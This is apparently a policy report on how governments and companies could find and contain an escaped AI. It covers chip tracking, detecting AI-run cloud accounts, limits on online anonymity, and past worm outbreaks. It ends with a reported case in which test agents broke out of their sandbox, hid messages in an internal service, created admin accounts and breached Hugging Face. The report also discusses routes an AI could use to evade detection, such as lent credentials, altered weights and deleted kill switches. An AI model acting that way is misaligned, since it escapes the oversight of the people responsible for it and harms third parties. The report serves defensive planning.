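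Estimates of how hard it is to verify the location of AI chips vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the cost of a software-only system at under $1 million for several years. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated location tracking through secure hardware as low in technological readiness. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, found that location checks could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" but had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. It recommended that a certified third party run the servers and that inspectors follow up suspicious results in person.

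The chip industry has made conflicting statements about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

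The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would require exported chips to have a security mechanism within a year of the Act becoming law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the mechanism could be pings, inspections or something else, and objects that owners could hide chips before a scheduled inspection. In November, negotiators were considering adding the Act to the annual defence bill.

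These measures are meant to stop chip smuggling, which remains a problem. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities, intermediaries in Southeast Asia and companies with layered ownership. But an escaped AI does not need to move any chips. If it breaks into a university's computing cluster, every processor stays where it should be and responds to pings correctly.

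A register of chips would still shorten the last step of an investigation. Once investigators had traced an attack to a cluster, they could use the register to find out who owned it and whom to call. In an emergency, a government could also use it as a list of sites to inspect or switch off. For that, the register should include chips in the country as well as exports.

However, registers leave out clusters below a certain size. MIRI earlier proposed a treaty under which states would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the proposal did not deal well enough with people who spread work over smaller clusters. An unregistered cluster of 16 processors could run eight copies of the mid-sized Qwen, which needs two processors per copy.

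### Searching beyond the data centres

Barnett and colleagues describe two scenarios for finding an escaped AI. In the optimistic one, the AI has spread only to a few data centres that responders can easily locate and shut off, perhaps by following its IP addresses. In the other, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet. They warn that tracking the AI down "could be very difficult or effectively impossible", and they are unsure whether shutting down a system this widely spread is technically feasible.

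An AI is harder to find on home computers than in a data centre, partly because there are more places to look. If 1,000 copies were hidden among 75 million home computers, inspectors picking machines at random would have to check about 75,000 to find one. A data centre also has an operator who knows the building and records who uses which machine. The owner of a home computer may know nothing about the program running on it, and the internet provider sees mostly encrypted traffic.

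Relatively few companies own most of the powerful hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of the other 29% is also in large data centres, because smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms have them too. But Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips leaves out gaming cards, and its figures for China exclude smuggled chips.

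The best estimate for ordinary devices covers only the United States. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the country has 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI processors. It calculates that using local devices would add 30% to 40% to US capacity for running models, which would make them about 23% to 29% of the new total.

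An escaped AI could not use most of that capacity well. Dunnmon and colleagues consider models of under 20 billion parameters, which correctly answered 88.7% of single questions in one study. Breaking into a server, however, takes many steps and a more capable model. But the models that fit on home hardware are improving quickly. Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, can run models that match the benchmark scores of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, although the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. A search plan that covers only data centres could therefore become outdated within a year or so.

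Other methods of finding hidden hardware also work best on large sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses infrared satellite images, which could reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but a gaming computer in a bedroom gives off less heat than an electric heater. The paper suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could still help find small, scattered clusters. Neither is much use if the hardware's owner does not know about the AI.

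Barnett and colleagues suggest two tools for finding the AI's writing: watermarks and AI text detectors. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text, invisible to readers but detectable by software. AI text detectors look for signs of machine writing that don't depend on a watermark. But whoever runs the weights can usually leave the watermark out, and because more than a billion people use AI, correctly identifying an email as AI-written narrows the search very little. These tools could be more useful for linking accounts, for instance if fifty freelancers with different names wrote in the same unusual way.

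### False alarms among ten million accounts

Cloud providers could also search their customers' accounts for signs of an escaped AI, such as an account that is active around the clock, starts machines in several countries and scans other networks for weaknesses. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and an escaped AI runs 100 of them. The provider's test catches 99% of the AI's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

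The test flags 99 of the AI's 100 accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 innocent ones, or about 10,000. Of the roughly 10,100 flagged accounts, only 99, just under 1%, belong to the AI. Although the test is very accurate, most of its alarms are false because innocent accounts outnumber the AI's by about 100,000 to one. For half of the alarms to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 100,000.

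If the provider automatically suspended every flagged account, it would therefore cut off about 100 innocent customers for each account the AI controlled. Some of those customers would be running hospital booking systems or payrolls. Others might be security companies hunting the AI, since they also scan networks at all hours. The AI could get more innocent customers suspended by deliberately causing false alarms.

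People could check the alarms by hand. At half an hour each, 10,100 alarms take about 5,000 hours, or a week's work for 126 people. A second test with the same accuracy would be much faster. If its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 98 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 91% would be right. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because a legitimate company that runs hundreds of AI agents day and night may look suspicious on both tests. If one in ten of the false alarms passed the second test, 1,000 innocent accounts would still be flagged and only 9% of the alarms would be right.

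Automatic suspension becomes more accurate as the outbreak grows. If the AI ran 100,000 of the 10 million accounts, the original test would give 99,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so 91% of automatic suspensions would be correct. By then, however, the outbreak would have doubled ten more times, and the provider would have missed the best time to act.

Early in an outbreak, a milder automatic response makes more sense. For a few hours, the provider could stop a flagged account from starting new machines or sending very large files, while leaving its existing services running. An innocent customer would lose some time, but a copy of the AI would have more difficulty multiplying before someone reviewed the account, though it could still do harm with the machines it had.

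Better evidence would justify a harsher response. If a developer's secret weights had leaked, the developer could give cloud providers a digital fingerprint of the file, and almost no innocent customer would have a match. This would not work for an open-weight model such as Qwen, because thousands of customers may be running the same file lawfully. An AI could also evade the check by changing or encrypting its weights, and many customers would object to a provider searching their storage.

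The test also misses one of the AI's 100 accounts. The AI could spread again from that account, so the provider would have to keep testing, and each test would raise new false alarms. Suspended customers would need a quick way to appeal, but the AI could appeal too, and its appeal would probably be persuasive.

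## Limiting anonymity online

Even if cloud and payment companies check their customers, an escaped AI may be able to get an email address, a phone number, a freelance profile and social media accounts from other services, many of which don't verify that a customer is human. If it passes as a person, it could use these to open more accounts, earn money and recruit helpers. Some researchers therefore want to make it harder to be anonymous online.

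AI models no longer have difficulty passing as people in conversation. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges had to tell a human from an AI model. When the model had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, are not much of a barrier. One program passes every challenge in a common version, with no more attempts than a person needs.

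### Real names and court orders

In real-name registration, a user gives a website their name and national identity number. The website checks these details against an official or commercial database and stores the result with the account. Other users may still see only a nickname, but the website can identify the user, and so can the police if they have the legal authority.

A milder design lets people use pseudonyms that a court can unmask. A person harmed by an account applies to the court, which weighs the harm against the user's privacy and may order the platform to reveal the information it has about the user. Stan (2026) reports in *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts* that the Australian state of Victoria wants to give a tribunal this power in vilification cases.

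If the account belonged to an AI, such an order might produce only a throwaway email address and the IP address of a hijacked machine. An independent body could instead verify all users when they sign up and release a name only on a court's order. That would give investigators more information, but they would still have to wait for the court.

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a human without revealing which one. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued for using it against AI-powered deception, drawing on research into anonymous credentials that goes back to the 1980s. A person enrols once with an issuer, such as a government, by showing a passport or other evidence that is hard to obtain without appearing somewhere in person. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential, then issues one.

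When the person later signs up for a website, their device proves that it holds a valid credential that nobody has used there before. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The website sees a pseudonym that works only there. It can ban that pseudonym, and the person cannot simply sign up again. But websites and issuers cannot combine their records to track someone across websites.

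Adler and colleagues relied on two things that AI could not do in 2024: pass as a person offline and break the best cryptography. They did not choose a single technical design. Porcelli describes one that uses anonymous tokens, which work roughly like tickets:

1. A person's digital wallet shows a state-issued credential to an issuer, which checks that it is valid.
2. The person's browser creates a batch of random tokens and disguises them.
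3. The issuer signs the disguised tokens without seeing what they are.
4. The browser removes the disguise and spends one token when it visits a website, which checks the signature.

The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by N. To have a token m signed, the browser picks a random number r and disguises m by sending the issuer m·rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ·r because the three numbers are chosen so that raising r to the power e and then to the power d gives back r. The browser divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The issuer never saw m, so it cannot recognise the token when the person spends it.

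If the issuer signs k tokens per person in each period, one person can appear on a website as at most k visitors in that period. If the website accepts several issuers, their limits add up. For example, three issuers that each give a person 20 tokens would let that person appear as up to 60 visitors.

Most of the parts for this system exist, but nobody has put them together. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026, with a credential unique to each person. Zero-knowledge proofs for such credentials take less than a second on a phone, though the EU's reference wallet app does not yet enable them. A more serious gap is that users can delete the pseudonym an issuer recognises them by and create another. Until that changes, an AI controlling one stolen wallet could keep collecting new batches of tokens.

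By its own count, World, a private iris-scanning system, has verified about 18 million people, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. A government that wanted to require proof of personhood in an emergency would therefore have to enrol almost everyone first.

### South Korea's experiment with real names

South Korea tried real-name registration on a national scale. From July 2007, 37 of its largest websites had to verify people's identities before letting them post, and by 2009 the rule covered 153 sites. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, explains that the rule was meant to reduce libel and abuse after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments. Most sites still displayed nicknames.

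Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), compared posts on two political forums from the 60 days before and after the law took effect. One forum showed nicknames and the other had always shown real names. They also examined the same periods in 2006, when the law did not change.

| Forum and type of post | Before the law, 2007 | After the law, 2007 | Same periods, 2006 |
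|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames: swear words | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95%, then 6.68% |
| Nicknames: slander | 31.19% | 22.73% | 29.16%, then 33.47% |
| Real names: swear words | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88%, then 5.17% |
| Real names: slander | 18.85% | 17.67% | 21.62%, then 17.84% |

Both kinds of abuse fell by more than a quarter on the nickname forum, although they had risen in the same period a year earlier. Abuse changed little on the real-name forum, which makes it more likely that the law caused the drop. But two forums are a small sample, and a study by the Korean regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9% (Poynter, 2012).

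Later evidence even links identity verification to more abusive comments. During the 2012 election campaign, some news sites had already stopped verifying users because the law was about to end. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compared 13,219 comments from 26 sites. On sites that still verified users, 18.1% of comments contained abusive language, compared with 11.5% on the others. Cho and Kwon suggest that the extra step may have put off casual commenters and left the most committed partisans. The sites were not a random sample, so other differences between their readers may explain part of the gap.

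The Korean system also gave criminals a reason to steal identities. In July 2011 hackers took the data of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of 49 million people. The data included names and encrypted registration numbers, which people used to verify their identities. Most large Korean sites had collected these numbers before 2007, so the law was only partly to blame. An AI that obtained such a database in readable form could try to register under millions of real names.

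The rule was also easy to get around, according to The Next Web's *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online* (2012). People could move to foreign websites, which did not have to verify their identities. The Constitutional Court said this had put Korean services at a disadvantage when it unanimously struck the law down in August 2012, BBC News' *South Korea's real-name net law is rejected by court* (2012) reports. The judges also found no sharp decline in illegal posts, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

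### China's online identity and the new age checks

Since June 2017, a Chinese cybersecurity law has required websites to verify their users' real names. Li and Hui, in *The Impact of Anonymity*, studied more than 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums and found that piracy fell very briefly, then rose in the long run. By contrast, *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* found that the quality of information on a Chinese investment platform improved after it began verifying names. Real names may discourage some people from misleading others, but that deterrent doesn't apply to an AI using someone else's name.

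In July 2025 China launched a national online identity service. Users register with the government through an app, using an identity document and a face scan, and receive an online number and certificate. They can then sign in to websites without giving each site their name. This reduces the number of companies that hold people's identities, but the government can still link the accounts to a person. The service is officially voluntary. Adler and colleagues note that privacy advocates objected when the government proposed it in 2024.

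Elsewhere, most new laws that limit anonymity aim to protect children. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced an EU Kids Act that would ban children under 13 from social media and children under 15 from having personal accounts. An EU app would check people's ages. Walsh (2026) objects in *The EU Kids Act is going to force identity verification* that a website cannot enforce age limits without checking adults too. Joe Mullin similarly argued on Techdirt in June that the legal risk from the KIDS Act, a package of bills in the United States, would push companies to check all users.

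The EU's app is close to proof of personhood, because a website can learn that a user is old enough without learning their name. But its rules cover only age. An AI that obtained an adult's proof of age would pass the check, and most websites where an AI might open an account have no reason to ask for proof of age.

Many people have avoided age checks by using a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. When Britain began enforcing age checks for pornography in July 2025, Proton VPN reported that its British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%. David Lang and colleagues found in 2025 that in American states with similar laws, searches for the largest pornography site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. An AI can use a VPN just as easily, or rent a server abroad.

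The Philippines has instead tried a law that makes people register their SIM cards, which should make it harder to open accounts that require a phone number. Sanz (2026) reports in *Tech professionals warn of privacy risks in proposed ID rule for Meta* that the law did not solve the country's cybercrime problem. The government now wants Meta, which owns Facebook, to accept the national identity card when it verifies accounts, according to Geronimo (2026) in *DICT bid to require National ID to social media*.

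### What a limit would have to cover

To constrain an escaped AI, limits on anonymity would have to cover the services it depends on. These are email and phone numbers, which people need to sign up for almost everything else, and the cloud, financial and freelance services that Barnett and colleagues would check. A real-name rule for comment sections would hardly affect the AI, which can run without posting comments. If nine out of ten email providers required proof of personhood, the AI would use the tenth. Other services would then have to reject that provider's addresses, which would also shut out all its human customers.

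The limit would also have to apply to existing accounts. Otherwise the AI could buy or hijack some of the many old ones. Porcelli cites Meta's estimate that about 4% of its monthly active users are false accounts and another 10% are duplicates.

Even complete limits on anonymity would not stop an AI that breaks into machines. In the experiments by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues, the agents did not have to sign up for anything to copy themselves. Such limits mainly affect an AI that rents its computers, works for money or tries to persuade people.

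Such an AI could borrow or buy a person's credential. Users of Idena, an earlier proof-of-personhood system, rented out the keys that showed they were human. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to an AI. Spammers have long done something similar with CAPTCHAs. By 2010 they could pay people as little as a dollar to solve a thousand.

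A limit of one account per person would still make large operations expensive. If people charged $50 to lend their credentials, an AI that needed 1,000 freelance accounts would have to find 1,000 willing people and pay them $50,000 in total, and any of them might report it. But an AI that needed only one cloud account would pay $50, far less than the $700 or more a month it costs to run even a small model. That one account could rent many machines unless the cloud provider also limited how much computing each credential can buy.

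Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire or requiring people to prove regularly that they still hold them, which would make stolen ones less useful. If people had to do this once a month, a credential stolen at a random moment would work for about two weeks on average. This would prevent an AI from collecting stolen credentials for years, but two weeks is plenty of time for it to copy itself.

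The privacy of these credentials also makes it harder to trace an AI. If a cloud provider bans an account opened with a lent credential, the AI can use the same credential at another provider, because neither can tell that the two accounts are linked. Investigators cannot identify the lender from the credential either, whereas real-name registration would give them someone to question. A government therefore has to choose between a system that limits how many accounts an AI can open but keeps users anonymous, and one that helps investigators trace users. A system that did both would have to let someone reverse the anonymity, and people would have to trust whoever had that power.

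Foreign issuers are another weakness. If a website accepts credentials from many countries, one corrupt or careless issuer can let in any number of AI accounts. In Porcelli's design, websites can stop accepting that issuer, but this also shuts out the real people who enrolled with it. If a website accepts only domestic credentials, it loses most of its foreign users.

Porcelli's proposal lets people pass their tokens to lawful AI agents, so that the agents can browse or shop for them. A website can then verify that a person vouched for an agent, but not whether that person still controls it.

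### The arguments over anonymity

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have joined, allows a state to restrict free expression only by law, for certain legitimate aims, and only as far as necessary. David Kaye, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on free expression, concluded in 2015 that anonymity deserves strong protection for this reason. He urged states not to require people to identify themselves to use online services.

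The Korean court reasoned similarly. It accepted that the real-name law had a legitimate aim but found that the state could pursue that aim in less restrictive ways, according to CYRILLA's *Identity Verification System on Internet*. The judges also worried that people would keep quiet for fear of punishment. The US Supreme Court, quoted by Adler and colleagues, has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

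Dissidents have the most obvious need for anonymity, because a government that knows who wrote a critical post can arrest the author. A person hiding from a violent former partner may need it just as much, because one leaked database or one curious employee could reveal where they are. Real-name rules also cause trouble for people whose names look false to a company. Cho and Kwon mention that Native American and LGBTQ users have had disputes with Facebook over its rules on names.

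When the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for real names online in February 2026, Reuter (2026) responded in *Eine Klarnamenpflicht schadet der Demokratie* that this would make many people's lives worse and threaten several fundamental rights. York and Lalwani (2026) add in *When No ID Means No Internet* that people debating age checks usually see them as trading some privacy for children's safety and overlook the right to access information. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a strict ID requirement could shut them out of essential services.

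Supporters of identification reply that people should be accountable for what they do online. The Korean court accepted this argument in a narrower case. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that in 2022 the court ruled, by five votes to four, that public institutions may verify the identity of people who post on their message boards. The majority expected this to discourage verbal abuse, defamation and illegal posts.

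Adler and colleagues reply that personhood credentials could protect anonymity. If AI accounts overwhelm the internet, websites that have no private way of recognising people may demand passports. This is a good argument for developing the credentials before an emergency, but Adler and colleagues acknowledge several remaining risks. People may censor themselves if they do not believe the system is private. Others may dismiss what people without credentials write. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. In Porcelli's design, the state can cut someone off by revoking their identity credential, which prevents them from getting new tokens once the old ones expire.

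An escaped AI would be a much stronger reason to restrict anonymity than insults on a forum, so a court might accept a measure that the Korean judges rejected. But a government would still struggle to convince the court that a general real-name rule was necessary. It would expose everyone, and an AI could avoid it by using a stolen identity or a foreign account. A limit on how much computing an unverified customer can rent would be much easier to defend, because it would affect far fewer people and target something the AI needs.

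### Whether an emergency limit would end

South Korea's experience suggests that limits on anonymity tend to spread. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, the country first required identity checks in 2004, only on election-related websites. A 2007 law extended them to large general sites, and a 2009 change lowered the threshold from 300,000 daily visitors to 100,000.

Removing the rule took years. The news site Media Today filed its complaint in April 2010, according to Open Net Korea's (2023) translation of the judgment, and the court ruled 28 months later. By then, the digital rights group Jinbonet had campaigned against the system for five years, according to APC, an international network to which it belongs. The original election rule lasted until 2021, when the court struck it down too, warning that the public would "self-censor" (translation published by Election Judgments).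 But the court has upheld identity checks for mobile phone contracts, according to a case summary on LegalEngine.

South Korea did not adopt these rules as emergency measures, and they might have ended sooner if they had come with an expiry date. But an emergency caused by an escaped AI would have no obvious end. As long as one copy might survive, officials could argue that lifting the limit was too dangerous, and nobody could prove them wrong. Companies and police forces would also find other uses for the identity records and would not want to lose them.

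A government could make the limit more likely to end by having the law expire every few months unless parliament renews it, and by requiring companies to delete the records when it expires. Proof of personhood would make deletion easier, because websites would not hold names. But the wallets and the software for checking them would remain, so a later government could reintroduce the requirement within days.

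## How earlier outbreaks were contained, from 1988 to 2026

Nobody has had to contain an AI running on machines that its developer cannot reach. But engineers have used several of the measures described above against computer worms, and in July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face had to stop AI agents that had left a test. In the four cases below, people brought the outbreak more or less under control, but each time relied on conditions that responders to an escaped AI may not have.

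### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached universities and laboratories across the United States within hours. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) estimates that the worm affected less than 5% of them, or fewer than 3,000 machines. The figure of 6,000 given in many accounts comes from a guess. Staff at MIT told a television crew that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 computers had the worm, and some journalists applied the 10% to the whole internet, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989).

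The worm deleted nothing, but it kept reinfecting the same machines. Morris had included a check for existing copies, but it often failed, and some machines ran so many copies that they became very slow or crashed. Administrators at Berkeley noticed the worm soon after it arrived because one machine was unusually busy. With a better check, the worm might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

No organisation was in charge of the response. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and a few other places captured copies of the worm, took them apart and shared what they learned by email and telephone. Within 12 hours of the worm's discovery, the Berkeley group had initial instructions for stopping it. By the following evening, Purdue had found that creating a directory with a particular name kept the worm from installing itself, and Berkeley had written fixes for all the flaws the worm used.

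Berkeley's first repair fixed only the mail program, although the worm had other ways in. At Purdue, machines with the repair caught the worm again that afternoon. According to Spafford, people at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the repair was not enough, but had not told everyone else.

Many sites had meanwhile cut off their email or their whole internet connection. Eichin and Rochlis call cutting off email a "serious mistake", because the worm could still spread by its other routes, while administrators no longer received the instructions for removing it. Some of these sites relayed email for others, so disconnecting them delayed critical messages by up to 20 hours. At 3:34 a.m., a friend of Morris anonymously posted three steps for stopping the worm, but the message took more than a day to get through. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. reached the University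 of Maryland at 9 p.m.

MIT and Berkeley never disconnected, so they could exchange code. Their experience shows that disconnecting made it harder for the people writing the repairs to share their work. Nobody measured how many infections disconnecting prevented, so it may have made sense for a site that had no experts and did not relay mail for others.

The responders also had to decide whom to trust. When the MIT team telephoned Berkeley in the early hours to exchange code, the person who answered suspected a trick. The team gave a number that Berkeley could check in a public directory, but nobody called back. An AI that can imitate a colleague's voice and writing would make it much harder to know whom to trust.

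About 50 people met in Baltimore the following week to review the outbreak. They concluded that the worm's quick defeat was due almost solely to the "old-boy" network of Unix experts. It also helped that the worm ran on only two families of computers, so most machines were never in danger, and that the leading universities had the source code of their operating systems and could repair them without waiting for a manufacturer.

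Outside this circle, many administrators learned of the worm from newspapers or television. Later that November, after a separate break-in, officials cut the links between the military and research networks and called this a "test", which led to two days of rumours. The American defence research agency DARPA then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate future responses. At first it covered only those two networks.

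Most sites were back online within a week, although some stayed disconnected for more than three weeks. Surviving copies of the worm kept trying to infect machines until early December, but by then they did little harm because the repairs had closed every route the worm used to spread.

### Conficker, from 2008

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft published an update for the Windows flaw that the worm exploited. It spread to several million machines and joined them into a botnet. Later versions also guessed weak passwords and spread on USB drives, so the update alone did not keep them out.

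Each day, a machine infected with Conficker calculated a new list of domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. Conficker's makers could calculate the same list, register one of the names and post instructions there. Defenders who had reverse-engineered the program could also calculate the names in advance and register them first. The defenders' servers would then receive the connections and record the infected machines' addresses. The defenders could not use these servers to make the machines remove Conficker, because it accepted only files that its makers had digitally signed.

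Early versions of Conficker produced 250 domain names a day, which would have cost about $2,500 a day to register at about $10 each. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition of security companies, researchers and internet organisations, later known as the Conficker Working Group, to take over or block the names. Within about a month the makers released a version that would produce 50,000 names a day from 1 April. Registering these would have cost $500,000 a day, so the group had to persuade about 110 registries, the organisations that manage endings such as .com or .de, to block the names instead. Many of the registries were in countries with little connection to the group.

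The group needed almost all of them. Each machine tried 500 of the 50,000 names a day, chosen at random. If a share u of the names was unblocked and the makers registered all of those, the chance that a machine reached at least one was

1 − (1 − u)⁵⁰⁰

With 1% of the names unblocked, the makers could have reached 99% of the active machines in one day. With 0.1% unblocked, they could still have reached 39%. If the names were divided evenly among the registries, a single registry that refused to help would have left about 455 open. The makers could have registered those for roughly $4,550 and reached 99% of the active machines in a day. Blocking had to be much more complete than in many outbreaks, because one successful contact was enough to give a machine new orders.

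The registries cooperated well, but about a week after 1 April the makers sent out an update that infected machines passed directly to one another, without using domain names. Some of the machines also received software that sent spam or sold fake virus protection. In its 2011 review, *Lessons Learned*, the group said its biggest success was keeping the makers from controlling the botnet, and its biggest failure was being unable to clean the infected machines.

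Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten measured that failure in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), using records from the defenders' servers. Nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years after the group took over its domain names, even though its makers had abandoned the botnet. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect from the national centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers. Conficker seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, an old version of Windows.

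Countries with less developed digital services and more unlicensed software did worse against Conficker. The usual clean-up efforts seemed not to reach the owners of the remaining machines, and some internet providers may have thought a botnet that nobody controlled was too harmless to bother their customers about. Conficker also switched off automatic updates and blocked security companies' websites, which made it harder for owners to remove even if they noticed it.

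The Working Group contained Conficker without eradicating it, and the containment lasted only as long as somebody blocked, every day, the domain names that infected machines checked for orders. This was tolerable because those machines did little without orders. A surviving copy of an AI could keep working without orders from anyone. It also need not use a formula to choose its addresses, so defenders could not calculate next month's addresses from a captured copy.

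### WannaCry, 2017

The WannaCry worm began spreading on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each Windows machine it infected and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. It used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and published a month earlier by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it. The worm hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

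Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless, unregistered domain name. He registered it for about $10, as he often did to track malware. He did not know that the worm checked this domain before doing anything else and stopped if it got an answer. About seven hours after the outbreak began, new copies around the world started shutting themselves down.

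WannaCry's makers may have included the check as a clumsy attempt to detect researchers' test environments, which often answer requests for any domain, but their reason is uncertain. The defence depended on an accident in the code. It did not restore files that the worm had already encrypted, and versions with a different domain or no working check appeared within days. These versions did far less damage, partly because some were faulty and partly because organisations were now hurrying to install the update.

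The protection also needed a working internet connection. If a hospital cut its outside link but left its internal network running, the worm could no longer reach the domain and would keep spreading inside the network. A company that blocked the domain as suspicious had the same problem. Attackers later flooded the server behind the domain with traffic, apparently to restart the worm, but Hutchins and others kept the server online. If a government had responded by switching off the domain name system, it would have disabled this protection, which was the most effective defence anyone had.

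Disconnecting systems as a precaution caused serious disruption in this outbreak too. Britain's National Audit Office (2017) found that the attack disrupted about a third of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. More than half of those trusts were not infected, but some had shut down their email and other systems to be safe. Staff used their own phones and WhatsApp to share information. The health department had written a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had not tested it locally, so it was unclear who should lead the response.

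An AI developer could build a similar check into the software that runs its models. The check might stop a careless thief or an accidental copy. But an escaped AI that controls its own machine could delete it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can write their own software without it.

### The OpenAI agents, from first alert to shutdown

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's research computers. The company could have stopped them at any time, but took weeks to realise it needed to.

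OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the hacking test so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used that service as a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen an agent use the service in both ways. The leaders who handled the incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

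On 26 June the agents gained administrator rights over the software service. The next day a monitoring tool warned that something was probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. A hacking alarm may be easy to dismiss when a hacking test has set it off.

By late on 4 July, the agents had overloaded the service until it stopped working. The next day, responders discovered that someone had taken control of it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and built a new copy, which also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, when the repaired service had been running for less than 47 hours, an agent reached the internet again through a separate flaw.

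Guan and colleagues had seen a worm adapt its attacks in an isolated laboratory network, but here the agents adapted to professional responders. The Morris worm also survived a first repair, but only because Morris had built in a second route. Once experts had closed every route he had built in, the worm could not find another.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how its staff responded without knowing whose AI had broken in. An AI tool that sorts security warnings flagged the intrusion. The staff closed the route the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

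Hugging Face also had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to help, because the log contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an emergency. If a government restricted open-weight models to keep them from an escaped AI, it could therefore also deprive the people hunting that AI of a useful tool.

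Hugging Face had protected its network, but the agents were still running at OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on 19 July, an alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster.

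The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder in its systems had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its evidence.

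The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's public admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that "at least a week" passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. Counted from the alert of 27 June, the delay was 23 days. The companies made the link through a routine request about passwords. If an AI had escaped from its developer's machines, there might be no second company investigating the same incident.

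### The clean-up at OpenAI

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that the agents had used for messages. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down six of the agents' programs. Later that day they blocked the hacking test from running, cut off the software service from the test environments, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

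By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the main model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a little-used saved version of a model from the same family.

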